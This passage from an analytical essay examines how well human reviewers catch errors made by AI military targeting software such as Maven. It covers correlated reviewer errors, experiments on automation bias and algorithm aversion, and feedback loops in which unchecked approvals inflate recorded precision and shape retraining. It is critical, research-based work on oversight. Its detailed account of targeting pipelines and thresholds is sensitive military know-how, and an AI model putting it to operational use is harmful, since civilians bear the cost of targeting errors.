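A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first missed. Suppose each of two reviewers catches half of the 100 errors, and either can stop a strike. If they err independently, the second catches half of the 50 that the first missed, and 25 get through. If they miss the same errors, 50 get through.

People who look at the same evidence tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Imagine that 40 of the 100 errors leave no trace in the file, perhaps because an old database lists a clinic as a barracks and every document in the file repeats the mistake. A careful reader can see the other 60, and each reviewer catches 50 of them. Two reviewers working separately would miss only about 2 of the visible errors, but even ten reviewers would miss all 40 of the hidden ones.

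If a single reviewer has a separate source, such as a recent report from someone in the town, that exposes 30 of the 40 hidden errors, the same level of care catches 75 of the 100 errors, more than ten reviewers catch without such a source. Adding reviewers also means rejecting more good nominations. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 percent of them by mistake, two together reject 19 percent.

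Palantir's documentation for Maven, which CSIS quotes, describes a "live, synchronized view" that users share, and Stanley describes a single display for everyone from the forward operator to the president. This prevents a headquarters and a forward unit from working with different maps. But if the shared map marks a clinic as a barracks, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander will all see a barracks, and their agreement will look like confirmation even though they all relied on the same map.

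The number of data sources offers little reassurance, because perhaps three of the 179 feeds cover a given building, and two of those may depend on the same old record. A language-model summary of those feeds adds no independent evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that these systems chain algorithms together, so one algorithm's flaws carry into the next. A detector that mistakes a water tank for a launcher could lead to a high ranking for the tank, a confident sentence about it in the summary and a recommended missile.

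A platform that lets a reviewer move from radar to video with a click makes it easier to compare independent sources. It would help if the screen showed where each item came from, so that a reviewer could tell three observations from one observation repeated three times. The House bill that would require a non-AI source for AI-generated targets addresses part of this problem.

### How a force could measure the catch rate

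The most direct method is to plant errors in an exercise. Organisers would mix nominations they know are wrong with ones they know are correct, then count how many of each the reviewers reject. This gives both c and r. Scarlet Dragon would be a natural place to do this because it already runs from finding a possible target to firing at it, with testers present. No catch rate from those exercises appears to be public.

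Errors in the test should be about as rare as in real operations, because reviewers would become far more suspicious than usual if half the nominations were wrong. The errors should include both wrong labels, such as a tractor labelled as a tank, and wrong inferences from correct labels, such as a real lorry that is carrying farm workers. Reviewers should be tested late in a long shift, with a realistic workload. Organisers could also compare which errors each reviewer missed, to see whether a second reviewer would catch errors the first one missed.

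A small test would give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they caught five of ten planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 80 percent. If they caught 50 of 100, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent.

Planting errors during a war would be dangerous because one might reach an aircraft. A force at war could instead use its logs, which can record how long a reviewer had a file open, which sources the reviewer opened, and how often the reviewer rejected a nomination. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's supporters expect it to improve accountability because the system tags every piece of data. But Newswav's *We want to use it for everything* reports that the United States may not be recording its use of AI in individual airstrikes. If so, investigators could not tell which strikes began with a machine's nomination.

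Logs also cannot show whether a reviewer was paying attention, since a file may stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer answers the telephone. They are more useful for detecting a failure to review. If someone approved a building as a target after four seconds without opening the video, that person did not examine the evidence, even if the procedure required it.

To find out whether approvals were correct, a force has to check some of them against a source that neither the software nor the reviewer used. Suppose reviewers approved 980 nominations and rejected 20. A separate team investigates a random sample of 200 approvals and finds that 16 are wrong, which suggests about 78 errors among the 980. If all 20 rejections were justified, the reviewers caught 20 of about 98 errors, or roughly 20 percent. These investigations are slow, but the team needs to do them only for a sample, ideally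 before the strikes.

The rate at which reviewers reject nominations is, on its own, almost no evidence of how well they catch errors. Suppose they reject 20 of 1,000 nominations. They may have caught all 20 errors, caught only 20 of 100, or rejected 20 good targets and approved every error. Critics who treat a low rejection rate as proof of rubber-stamping and officials who treat it as proof of good software are therefore making the same mistake. A high rate is no more informative, since reviewers who reject at random can also produce one.

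According to Just Security, a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would require evidence that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and machines work together. Schiff's bill comes closer to measuring human review because it covers the operator as well as the software. Just Security notes that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

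### Whether the saved time goes into review

The military case for software like Maven is that it frees people to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Collecting data by hand also causes errors. Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device ran out of battery, reset to its own position when it restarted, and directed a missile onto the Americans using it. A map showing friendly troops beside the target might have revealed the mistake.

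Cukor's figures imply that an analyst spends 3 percent of a twelve-hour shift, or about 22 minutes, on analysis. If software halved the time spent on collection, the analyst would have about 371 minutes for analysis, seventeen times as much. The force could then nominate up to seventeen times as many targets without spending less analysis time on each one.

Forces may not stop there. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. If the number of nominations also rose fiftyfold, our imaginary analyst would have about 7 minutes for each, a third of the time available before. The same software can therefore make review much better or much worse, depending on how many extra targets commanders ask for.

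CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and Stanley writes that Maven's designers built tools to "amplify human judgment". Their evidence covers speed, staffing and the number of targets. Neither reports what share of errors reviewers caught, or compares the time reviewers spent on each target before and after Maven.

Some evidence shows people using their judgement well. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. These soldiers understood the software's limits and had the power to act on them. However, they were responding to a decline across many detections, which is easier to notice than one wrong building in a list of plausible ones.

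GZERO Media reports Manson's description of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. This is only one person, and the detections may all have been correct. Experiments on automation bias better show how common this behaviour is. Manson also told Hendrix that, when she studied the system in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of the six points in the decision cycle where a human had been involved, though a person still made the final decision to strike.

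If the time saved had led to better review, fewer civilians might have died, other things being equal. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis covers the early years in Somalia, and which strikes used the software remains classified. Commanders may also have changed how often or where they attacked, so the analysis can't show that Maven caused the rise in deaths, but it doesn't support the claim that review improved either.

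Just Security reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for assessing civilian harm and reviewing operations afterwards. The people who did this work could have told reviewers which of their approvals were wrong, so a military that wanted to use faster software to target more carefully would have reason to keep them.

Manson told Hendrix that outsiders could judge whether the military is moving faster than it can vet targets only if it disclosed how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Congress does not seem to have that information either. Early in the Iran war, NOTUS asked Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. According to its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Rogers did not have enough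 detail to know and was not looking for it, saying "My plate is full already."

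## Experiments on how AI advice changes human decisions

No armed force appears to have published how often its reviewers catch errors made by targeting software. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public, cadets or serving personnel make simulated military decisions with advice from a machine that may be wrong.

Researchers look for two opposite failings, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is trusting a machine's output too much. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a bakery because software labelled it a rocket workshop. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. If software normally marks schools near a target but misses one, an officer who relies on the marks may never look for it. Algorithm aversion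 is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than human judgment.

People have died both because operators relied too much on automated systems and because they rejected correct output. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. A habit of leaving the system on its automated settings made the error more dangerous. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their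 own wrong judgement.

Ordering crews to distrust the machine might have saved the three airmen, but the opposite order might have saved the airliner. Accidents cannot show how often crews trust the machine too much or too little, because investigators rarely study cases where a crew handled its advice well.

The problem predates today's AI. Cummings, an engineer, examined which tasks the US Navy should automate for operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles, and which it should leave to them. A test of a simple prototype revealed a potential for automation bias. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings argued that ethical problems of this kind are partly problems of interface design, and that designers often fail to recognise this.

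### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some features hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In a few rounds they received no advice. The survey described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

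Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, those with a modest background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with slight experience trust it too much, and people with more experience know when to question it.

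The numbers fit that account, but the switching rate is not a measure of bias, because it includes switches from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong. Many participants also had good reason to take advice. On average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, with no time limit and nothing hidden, when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart is sensible to follow an adviser described as well tested, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

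### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

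The main analysis uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
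| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Since the advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, the chance that a person follows wrong advice is about twice as high. Kahn and colleagues estimate that chance in a separate analysis of 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. They find 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The cadets' rate is uncertain because they made only 20 such errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

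Even the adjusted rates probably understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer. Participants who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it when the AI recommended it. Civilians got only 52 percent of their practice rounds right, so many were probably wrong before they saw the AI's advice.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much weaker evidence. The researchers counted a person as rejecting correct advice if the person did not switch after receiving it, even when the AI had agreed with the person's first answer. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, cadets kept their answer in 229 of those, or 89 percent. They are very unlikely to have rejected the advice that often. Cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, so the AI probably agreed with them in most of these rounds.

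Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The counts imply that the measure also includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. If so, it can't support the paper's conclusions that aversion was far more common than bias and that cadets were about as averse as civilians. To measure aversion, the researchers would have to count only the rounds in which the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong.

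The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but in the adjusted analysis neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, whereas the cadets answered three years later as part of a course.

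Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised both. Relying on such a label helps a reviewer if the testing was thorough and relevant, but it makes the reviewer easier to mislead if a force tested its software in one region and uses it in another.

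### Random advice about drone strikes

People deferred to the AI far more often in two experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

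The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, which took place online, had 423. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72 percent for first answers to 54 percent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 percent in the second, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but this evidently did little to stop participants from changing correct answers when it disagreed.

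The robot's manner made little difference in the online experiment. People changed their minds in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65 percent with a version that showed its answer only in a text box. A targeting screen looks much more like the text box, so its lack of a friendly face is little reason to expect operators to be swayed less.

When the robot agreed with participants, they almost always kept their answer and became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, even though the agreement was random. An officer with doubts about a target could likewise lose them when software confirms it.

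Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust AI. Participants did trust the robot more than its reliability warranted, but they had little chance to discover how reliable it was because they never learned whether an answer was right. Someone who was right 72 percent of the time would agree with a perfect robot in about nine of the twelve rounds and with a random one in about six, a difference few people would notice while struggling to remember symbols. The experiments show how readily people defer when they are unsure and cannot check, but they are weaker evidence on whether people would ignore clear signs that a machine is faulty.

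When the AI disagreed with them, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as a reluctance to kill even in a simulation. They were also more likely to keep a first answer that was right than a wrong one. Participants therefore still used some judgement, but not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

### Soldiers who were wary of the machine

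The largest experiment with military personnel found the opposite tendency. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system that armed forces use in targeting. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reports that 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments using the replica.

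*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for claiming, without testing it, that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

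This study is closer to target approval than the aircraft experiments are, because its participants were military personnel deciding whether to approve a strike. It is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine over a person. But officers can trust software less than they trust analysts and still miss most of its errors. In an invented example, officers approve 80 percent of the wrong targets that analysts propose and 70 percent of those that software proposes. They are averse to the algorithm but catch only 30 percent of its errors. A study can therefore find no automation bias, meaning extra deference to machines, among reviewers who catch very few errors.

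In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to people's decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared holding an object such as a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. The rules required them to positively identify hostile intent before shooting. Some clips carried labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees seemed to trust their own eyes enough to give the labels no significant weight.

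The experiment included 81 people, so it could have missed a small effect, and Dobos and colleagues warn against assuming that the software would make no difference in battle. Their result is also unwelcome for armies that hope to save civilians with such software, because a trainee who ignores a false label of "rifle" may also ignore a correct label of "camera".

Officers' stated attitudes are also cautious. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer considered imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random, so Lushenko could see which ones raised or lowered trust. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the nine features covered how a force uses the system, the results and the oversight. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when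 humans kept some control and when there was international oversight.

Lushenko argues that these conditions contradict the view that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The conditions do show that officers have standards for AI in general, but an attitude survey does not measure whether an officer applies those standards to the fortieth nomination of a night shift.

### What people could see for themselves

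These results may differ largely because some participants could check the advice more easily than others. The Australian trainees could watch a person raise a rifle, and the labels did not sway them. The cadets could compare a partly hidden aircraft with a guide, and wrong advice misled them in about one round in twelve. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory, and they gave in to it most of the time.

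This comparison can't prove the point because the experiments differ in too many other ways, but results within individual experiments support it. In the nine-country survey, people switched more often in the harder rounds, where more of the aircraft was hidden. In the first drone experiment, people who reversed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer.

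If this explanation is right, the danger depends heavily on the kind of target. A reviewer with clear video of a tank can reject a wrong label, but a reviewer with only a man's membership score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

Advice can also change people's value judgements when the facts stay the same. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then used a five-point scale to choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After their first choice, they received advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and chose again. They then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and made a final choice.

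After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer. The question had no correct answer, so the changes were not errors, and some cadets may have reconsidered only because someone asked them again. Still, if a commander's view of what civilian harm is excessive can shift within minutes, the last advice to arrive may carry undue weight. Targeting software that displays military value prominently and puts civilian harm on a separate page could bias the proportionality judgement even if all its information is accurate.

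### From the laboratory to target nomination

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas a reviewer of nominations starts from the proposed answer, which is Wood's objection to decision support. A person who has not yet formed a view can agree without changing their mind, so the aircraft results may understate the influence of a nomination. None of these experiments tested this by comparing advice given before participants answered with advice given after.

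Participants in the aircraft task could also see the right answer in the picture, at least in the easier rounds. But officers usually have to infer whether a man fights or cooks for an armed group, so the cadets' 8.3 percent is a poor guide to how often officers would accept a wrong nomination of that kind.

The AI also made far more errors than a usable targeting system would. It was wrong about half the time in both the aircraft and the drone experiments. A more accurate system can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has reasonably learned that checking rarely finds an error, and so gives the 201st less attention, whether it is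 right or wrong.

The participants also worked under little pressure. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and they did not have to review targets through the night, meet a quota or justify a refusal to a general. Pressure can raise or lower approval rates, although the review times reported in Gaza have strengthened the assumption that it raises them. An officer who expects to face an inquiry after a wrongful strike may reject sound advice, and the Israeli personnel were most wary of the software when the expected civilian harm was greatest.

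An organisation can also make the errors associated with automation bias even when its staff have no such bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If a headquarters orders its reviewers to approve every nomination above a certain score unless they find contrary evidence, a sceptical officer will let through the same errors as a gullible one. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this, and Kahn and colleagues suggest testing whole teams instead.

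The biggest gap in this evidence concerns errors of omission, where people miss a problem because they were not warned about it. The aircraft experiments could measure only errors of commission, because participants could not correct an error that the adviser had failed to mention. Yet a missing warning may be what kills civilians. If a program checks a target against a list of protected sites and finds no match, the reviewer sees no warning, whether there is no clinic nearby or the clinic is missing from an outdated list.

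In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a related danger, that AI determines which options reach commanders before they weigh any alternatives. To test whether people notice this filtering, researchers could hide a clearly better option and count how many participants ask for it.

### What reduces the errors

Governments have mostly relied on training. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which urges states to train personnel well enough to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The cadets' results offer some support for this approach but do not show which part of their education helped, if any did. In the nine-country survey, people with a modest background in AI switched more often than people with almost none. If background caused the difference, a short introductory course could make reviewers more trusting,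 and only deeper training would make them more careful.

Training in the particular system matters more than general knowledge of AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that misunderstanding a system's capabilities or limits contributes significantly to harm, and recommends qualification standards for users. Such a standard might require an officer to show, on test cases, that they know the program confuses pipes with rockets before they can approve its nominations. But CSET's study of Airbus and Boeing aircraft found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

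Independent verification has better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a recent review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the machine's output and check it against something else. This fits the contrast between the trainees who trusted what they saw and the drone operators who had nothing to consult. A screen could, for example, keep the "approve" button locked until the reviewer has opened the original footage and recorded what it shows. This would at least ensure that the reviewer looks, though looking helps only if the question can be answered from the footage.

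Another remedy, described by Holbrook and colleagues, is to use "cognitive forcing functions", design features that push users to reason instead of going along with a first impression. A system might require users to deliberate for a time before it shows its recommendation, or show it only on request. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such features reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might also help with life-and-death decisions, but have not tested this.

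Judging before seeing the AI's advice is not enough on its own, because Holbrook's participants did so and most still deferred to the AI. Their initial opinions rested on a glimpse of a symbol. Judging first should work better when a reviewer has evidence that can support a firm view, such as several days of footage or a report from someone who has been inside the building.

In target nomination, it is also hard to have reviewers judge a building before they know the program's advice. Even if the program's label and score are hidden, the reviewer knows that every building in the queue has been proposed as a target. To get an independent opinion, staff would have to mix in ordinary buildings that nobody had proposed and ask the reviewer to describe each one before seeing any label. If the reviewer described a proposed command post as "a house, probably a family", the force would have a reason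 to check the nomination again.

Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. In the Israeli experiments, according to the study's abstract, explanatory features reduced aversion to the software and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That is an improvement if the software was right, but the same explanations could also lead people to approve wrong targets. We can't tell which happened from a smaller gap between software and human analysts. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI.

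Suppose a reviewer reads on the screen that a program flagged a man because he phoned three known fighters and changed his phone twice. This may accurately describe how the program reached its score. It also sounds like evidence against the man, although he may be a plumber with customers all over town. To be useful to the reviewer, the explanation would have to include facts that count against the nomination, such as how many plumbers with similar records the program has wrongly flagged.

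Wood and Rebera doubt that technical fixes of this sort can solve most of the problem. They would rather forces cultivate officers' practical judgement and intuition, and they treat judgement as a resource that a force can use up. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no trial of any training programme. But if they are right that judgement runs out, a headquarters that wants careful reviews has to limit how many decisions each officer makes in a shift.

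Reviewers may also need regular practice without the software, though this may not undo biases they have already learned from it. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with the help of a biased AI. When the researchers took the AI away, participants kept making its characteristic errors, and in one experiment the errors did not fade as the unaided trials continued. Participants also extended the bias to ambiguous images. They seem to have learned the AI's faulty rule. An officer who has spent months approving a program's nominations could therefore judge an unlabelled building before seeing any advice and still classify it as the program would.

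## How approvals and strikes feed back into the system

Officers who work with a program for months may start to classify buildings the way it does. The program can also learn from the officers. Suppose reviewers approve most of the nominations from a target profile. If staff store each approval as a correct answer, developers can use those answers to measure the program's precision, adjust its threshold and train its next version. Any errors the reviewers missed would then affect the precision estimate, the threshold and the training.

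### Approvals stored as correct answers

In a hypothetical case, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers reject 20 of those and approve the other 980 nominations. A developer who counts every approval as correct will record a precision of 98 percent, but the true figure is 90 percent.

As long as reviewers reject no good nominations, the recorded error rate is the true share of wrong nominations (w) multiplied by the catch rate (c):

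recorded error rate = w × c

Here that is 10 percent times 20 percent, or 2 percent. If the reviewers had caught 80 of the errors, the record would show 8 percent. The same program therefore looks worse when its reviewers catch more errors, and perfect if they approve everything. A force that chose between two programs by their approval rates could pick the one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

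A recorded precision of 98 percent also gives a commander a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose this adds 1,000 nominations, 300 of them wrong, and reviewers still catch 20 percent of the errors.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 400 |
| Targets approved | 980 | 1,920 |
| Wrong targets approved | 80 | 320 |
| Recorded precision | 98% | 96% |
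| True precision | 90% | 80% |

A commander who insists on at least 95 percent would see no reason to raise the threshold again, although four times as many wrong targets now get through.

Training the next version on the approvals can cause further harm. Eighty wrong labels probably matter little if they are scattered among thousands of correct ones. But if 50 of the 80 people wrongly labelled are labourers with prepaid phones, the new version trains on 50 more "members" who fit that description and will tend to score other labourers higher. Reviewers who see those scores have more reason to approve, and their approvals become the next set of training examples.

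### What is public about retraining

Armed forces retrain targeting software on feedback from their staff. It is not established whether any of them stores approvals as correct answers, so the loop described above is an inference from how such programs learn.

The best-documented feedback in Project Maven came from corrections. According to C4ISRNET, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, then the project's deputy chief, told a Washington symposium that analysts had a button marked "train AI". If the software labelled a palm tree as a person, the analyst pressed the button, and the system saved the video frames before and after the mistake. Other staff relabelled the frames, and developers retrained the software and sent it back, sometimes within a day. At US Africa Command, staff did this six times in five days. Operators could also change the confidence threshold themselves, for example lowering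 it from 80 to 20 percent to see objects they might otherwise miss.

This process fixes mistakes that an analyst notices in a picture. Some of the labellers were airmen waiting for security clearances. They could tell a person from a palm tree but could hardly have known whether that person was a fighter or a farm worker.

Corrections of this kind can also change which errors remain. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 errors were visible in the file and 40 were hidden. If retraining removes 50 of the visible ones, the program makes half as many mistakes, but 40 of the remaining 50 are hidden, so a reviewer who relies on the file can catch at most a fifth of them.

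Less is known about today's Maven Smart System. CSIS says users validate the software's labels and watch the effects of strikes through live sensor feeds, but does not report whether the labels or the damage assessments are used for training. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists aims that include getting better at turning analysts' recorded observations into training labels and giving models more feedback from analysts. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, also said it was starting to train industry models on its own reports (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). A report that began with a Maven detection could therefore be used for training, unless the agency keeps such reports apart from those that analysts produced on their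 own.

At a conference in Tel Aviv, the commander of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, gave a more direct account of software that scores people. The press identified the officer only as Colonel Yoav. According to The Jerusalem Post, staff start with a known group, calculate its members' close contacts and other features, rank the results and set thresholds. They then use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* adds that the input was a list of "previously incriminated people", and that the unit updated the system about 150 times during the 2021 operation in Gaza.

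That is about 15 updates a day over roughly ten days. Some may have added data or fixed software without any retraining, and Yoav did not say what feedback the officers gave. But few investigations of who died in a strike finish within hours, so any retraining at that pace must have relied mostly on what officers already believed.

### Sensors follow earlier finds

A second feedback loop involves the drones and satellites that supply the evidence. Suppose a northern and a southern district contain equal numbers of hidden weapons stores, and a drone flight over either has a 10 percent chance of finding one. Earlier flights happened to be mostly over the north, so the record shows 60 finds there and 10 in the south. Staff divide the next 700 flights in the same proportion. The 600 northern flights find 60 stores and the 100 southern flights find 10, which brings the totals to 120 and 20. The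 new data therefore seem to confirm that the north has six times as many stores.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this problem for police patrols. They imagine an urn that holds balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

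When both districts have the same crime rate, patrols should split evenly in the long run, but nothing in the process moves them towards an even split. Ensign and colleagues show that a district's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With 60 northern and 10 southern balls, the north's long-run share averages 86 percent and will almost always be between 75 and 95 percent.

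The result is more extreme when the districts' crime rates differ. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the second district eventually receives practically all the patrols, although a fair division would be 48 to 52. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes another visit more likely, so the small advantage compounds. Ensign and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on drug-use data from Oakland, California. In a comparison of two districts, one should have received 57 percent of the patrols but ended up with all of them when the model counted only crimes that police discovered.

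Reports from residents reduce the distortion because they do not depend on where the patrol went. If such reports carry half the weight in the 10-and-11-percent example, the study's equation gives the first district 46 percent of the patrols, close to the correct 48. That result assumes that residents of both districts report crimes at their true rates. People in a war zone may be afraid to contact the force bombing them, and an agency may have the most informers where it already works.

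Ensign and colleagues propose discounting discoveries from places that police visit often. In the drone example, staff would divide the number of stores found by the number of flights, which gives one store per ten flights in both districts. The correction works only if some flights continue over the south, because a district that nobody watches produces no finds to adjust.

War differs from the model in ways that could weaken the loop. A force that destroys the stores it finds may run out of them in the north, and it would then send drones elsewhere as finds there fell. A second look at a nominated building can also show that it is a bakery rather than a store. Repeated surveillance misleads staff when they take the lack of finds in the south as evidence that the south has few stores.

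The United States does use detections to help direct sensors. NGA uses AI to alert the people who task satellites, and plans a service that continuously suggests what to photograph next. Whitworth called the agency's approach to collection "predictive". It is unclear how much earlier nominations influence these choices, so the policing study shows a risk for targeting but not how large it is.

### Outcomes known for only some of the cases

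Strikes create another gap in the data. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains this problem, known as selective labels, with an example from small loans. The lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approves the application. When the officer refuses it, the lender cannot tell whether software that would have approved it was right.

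A model trained on such outcomes estimates something narrower than its users may think. Let Y = 1 mean that a person is a member of an armed group, X the person's recorded features, and D = 1 that a reviewer approved the nomination. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y = 1 | X). This is the share of members among approved people with those features, which may be very different from the share among everyone who has them.

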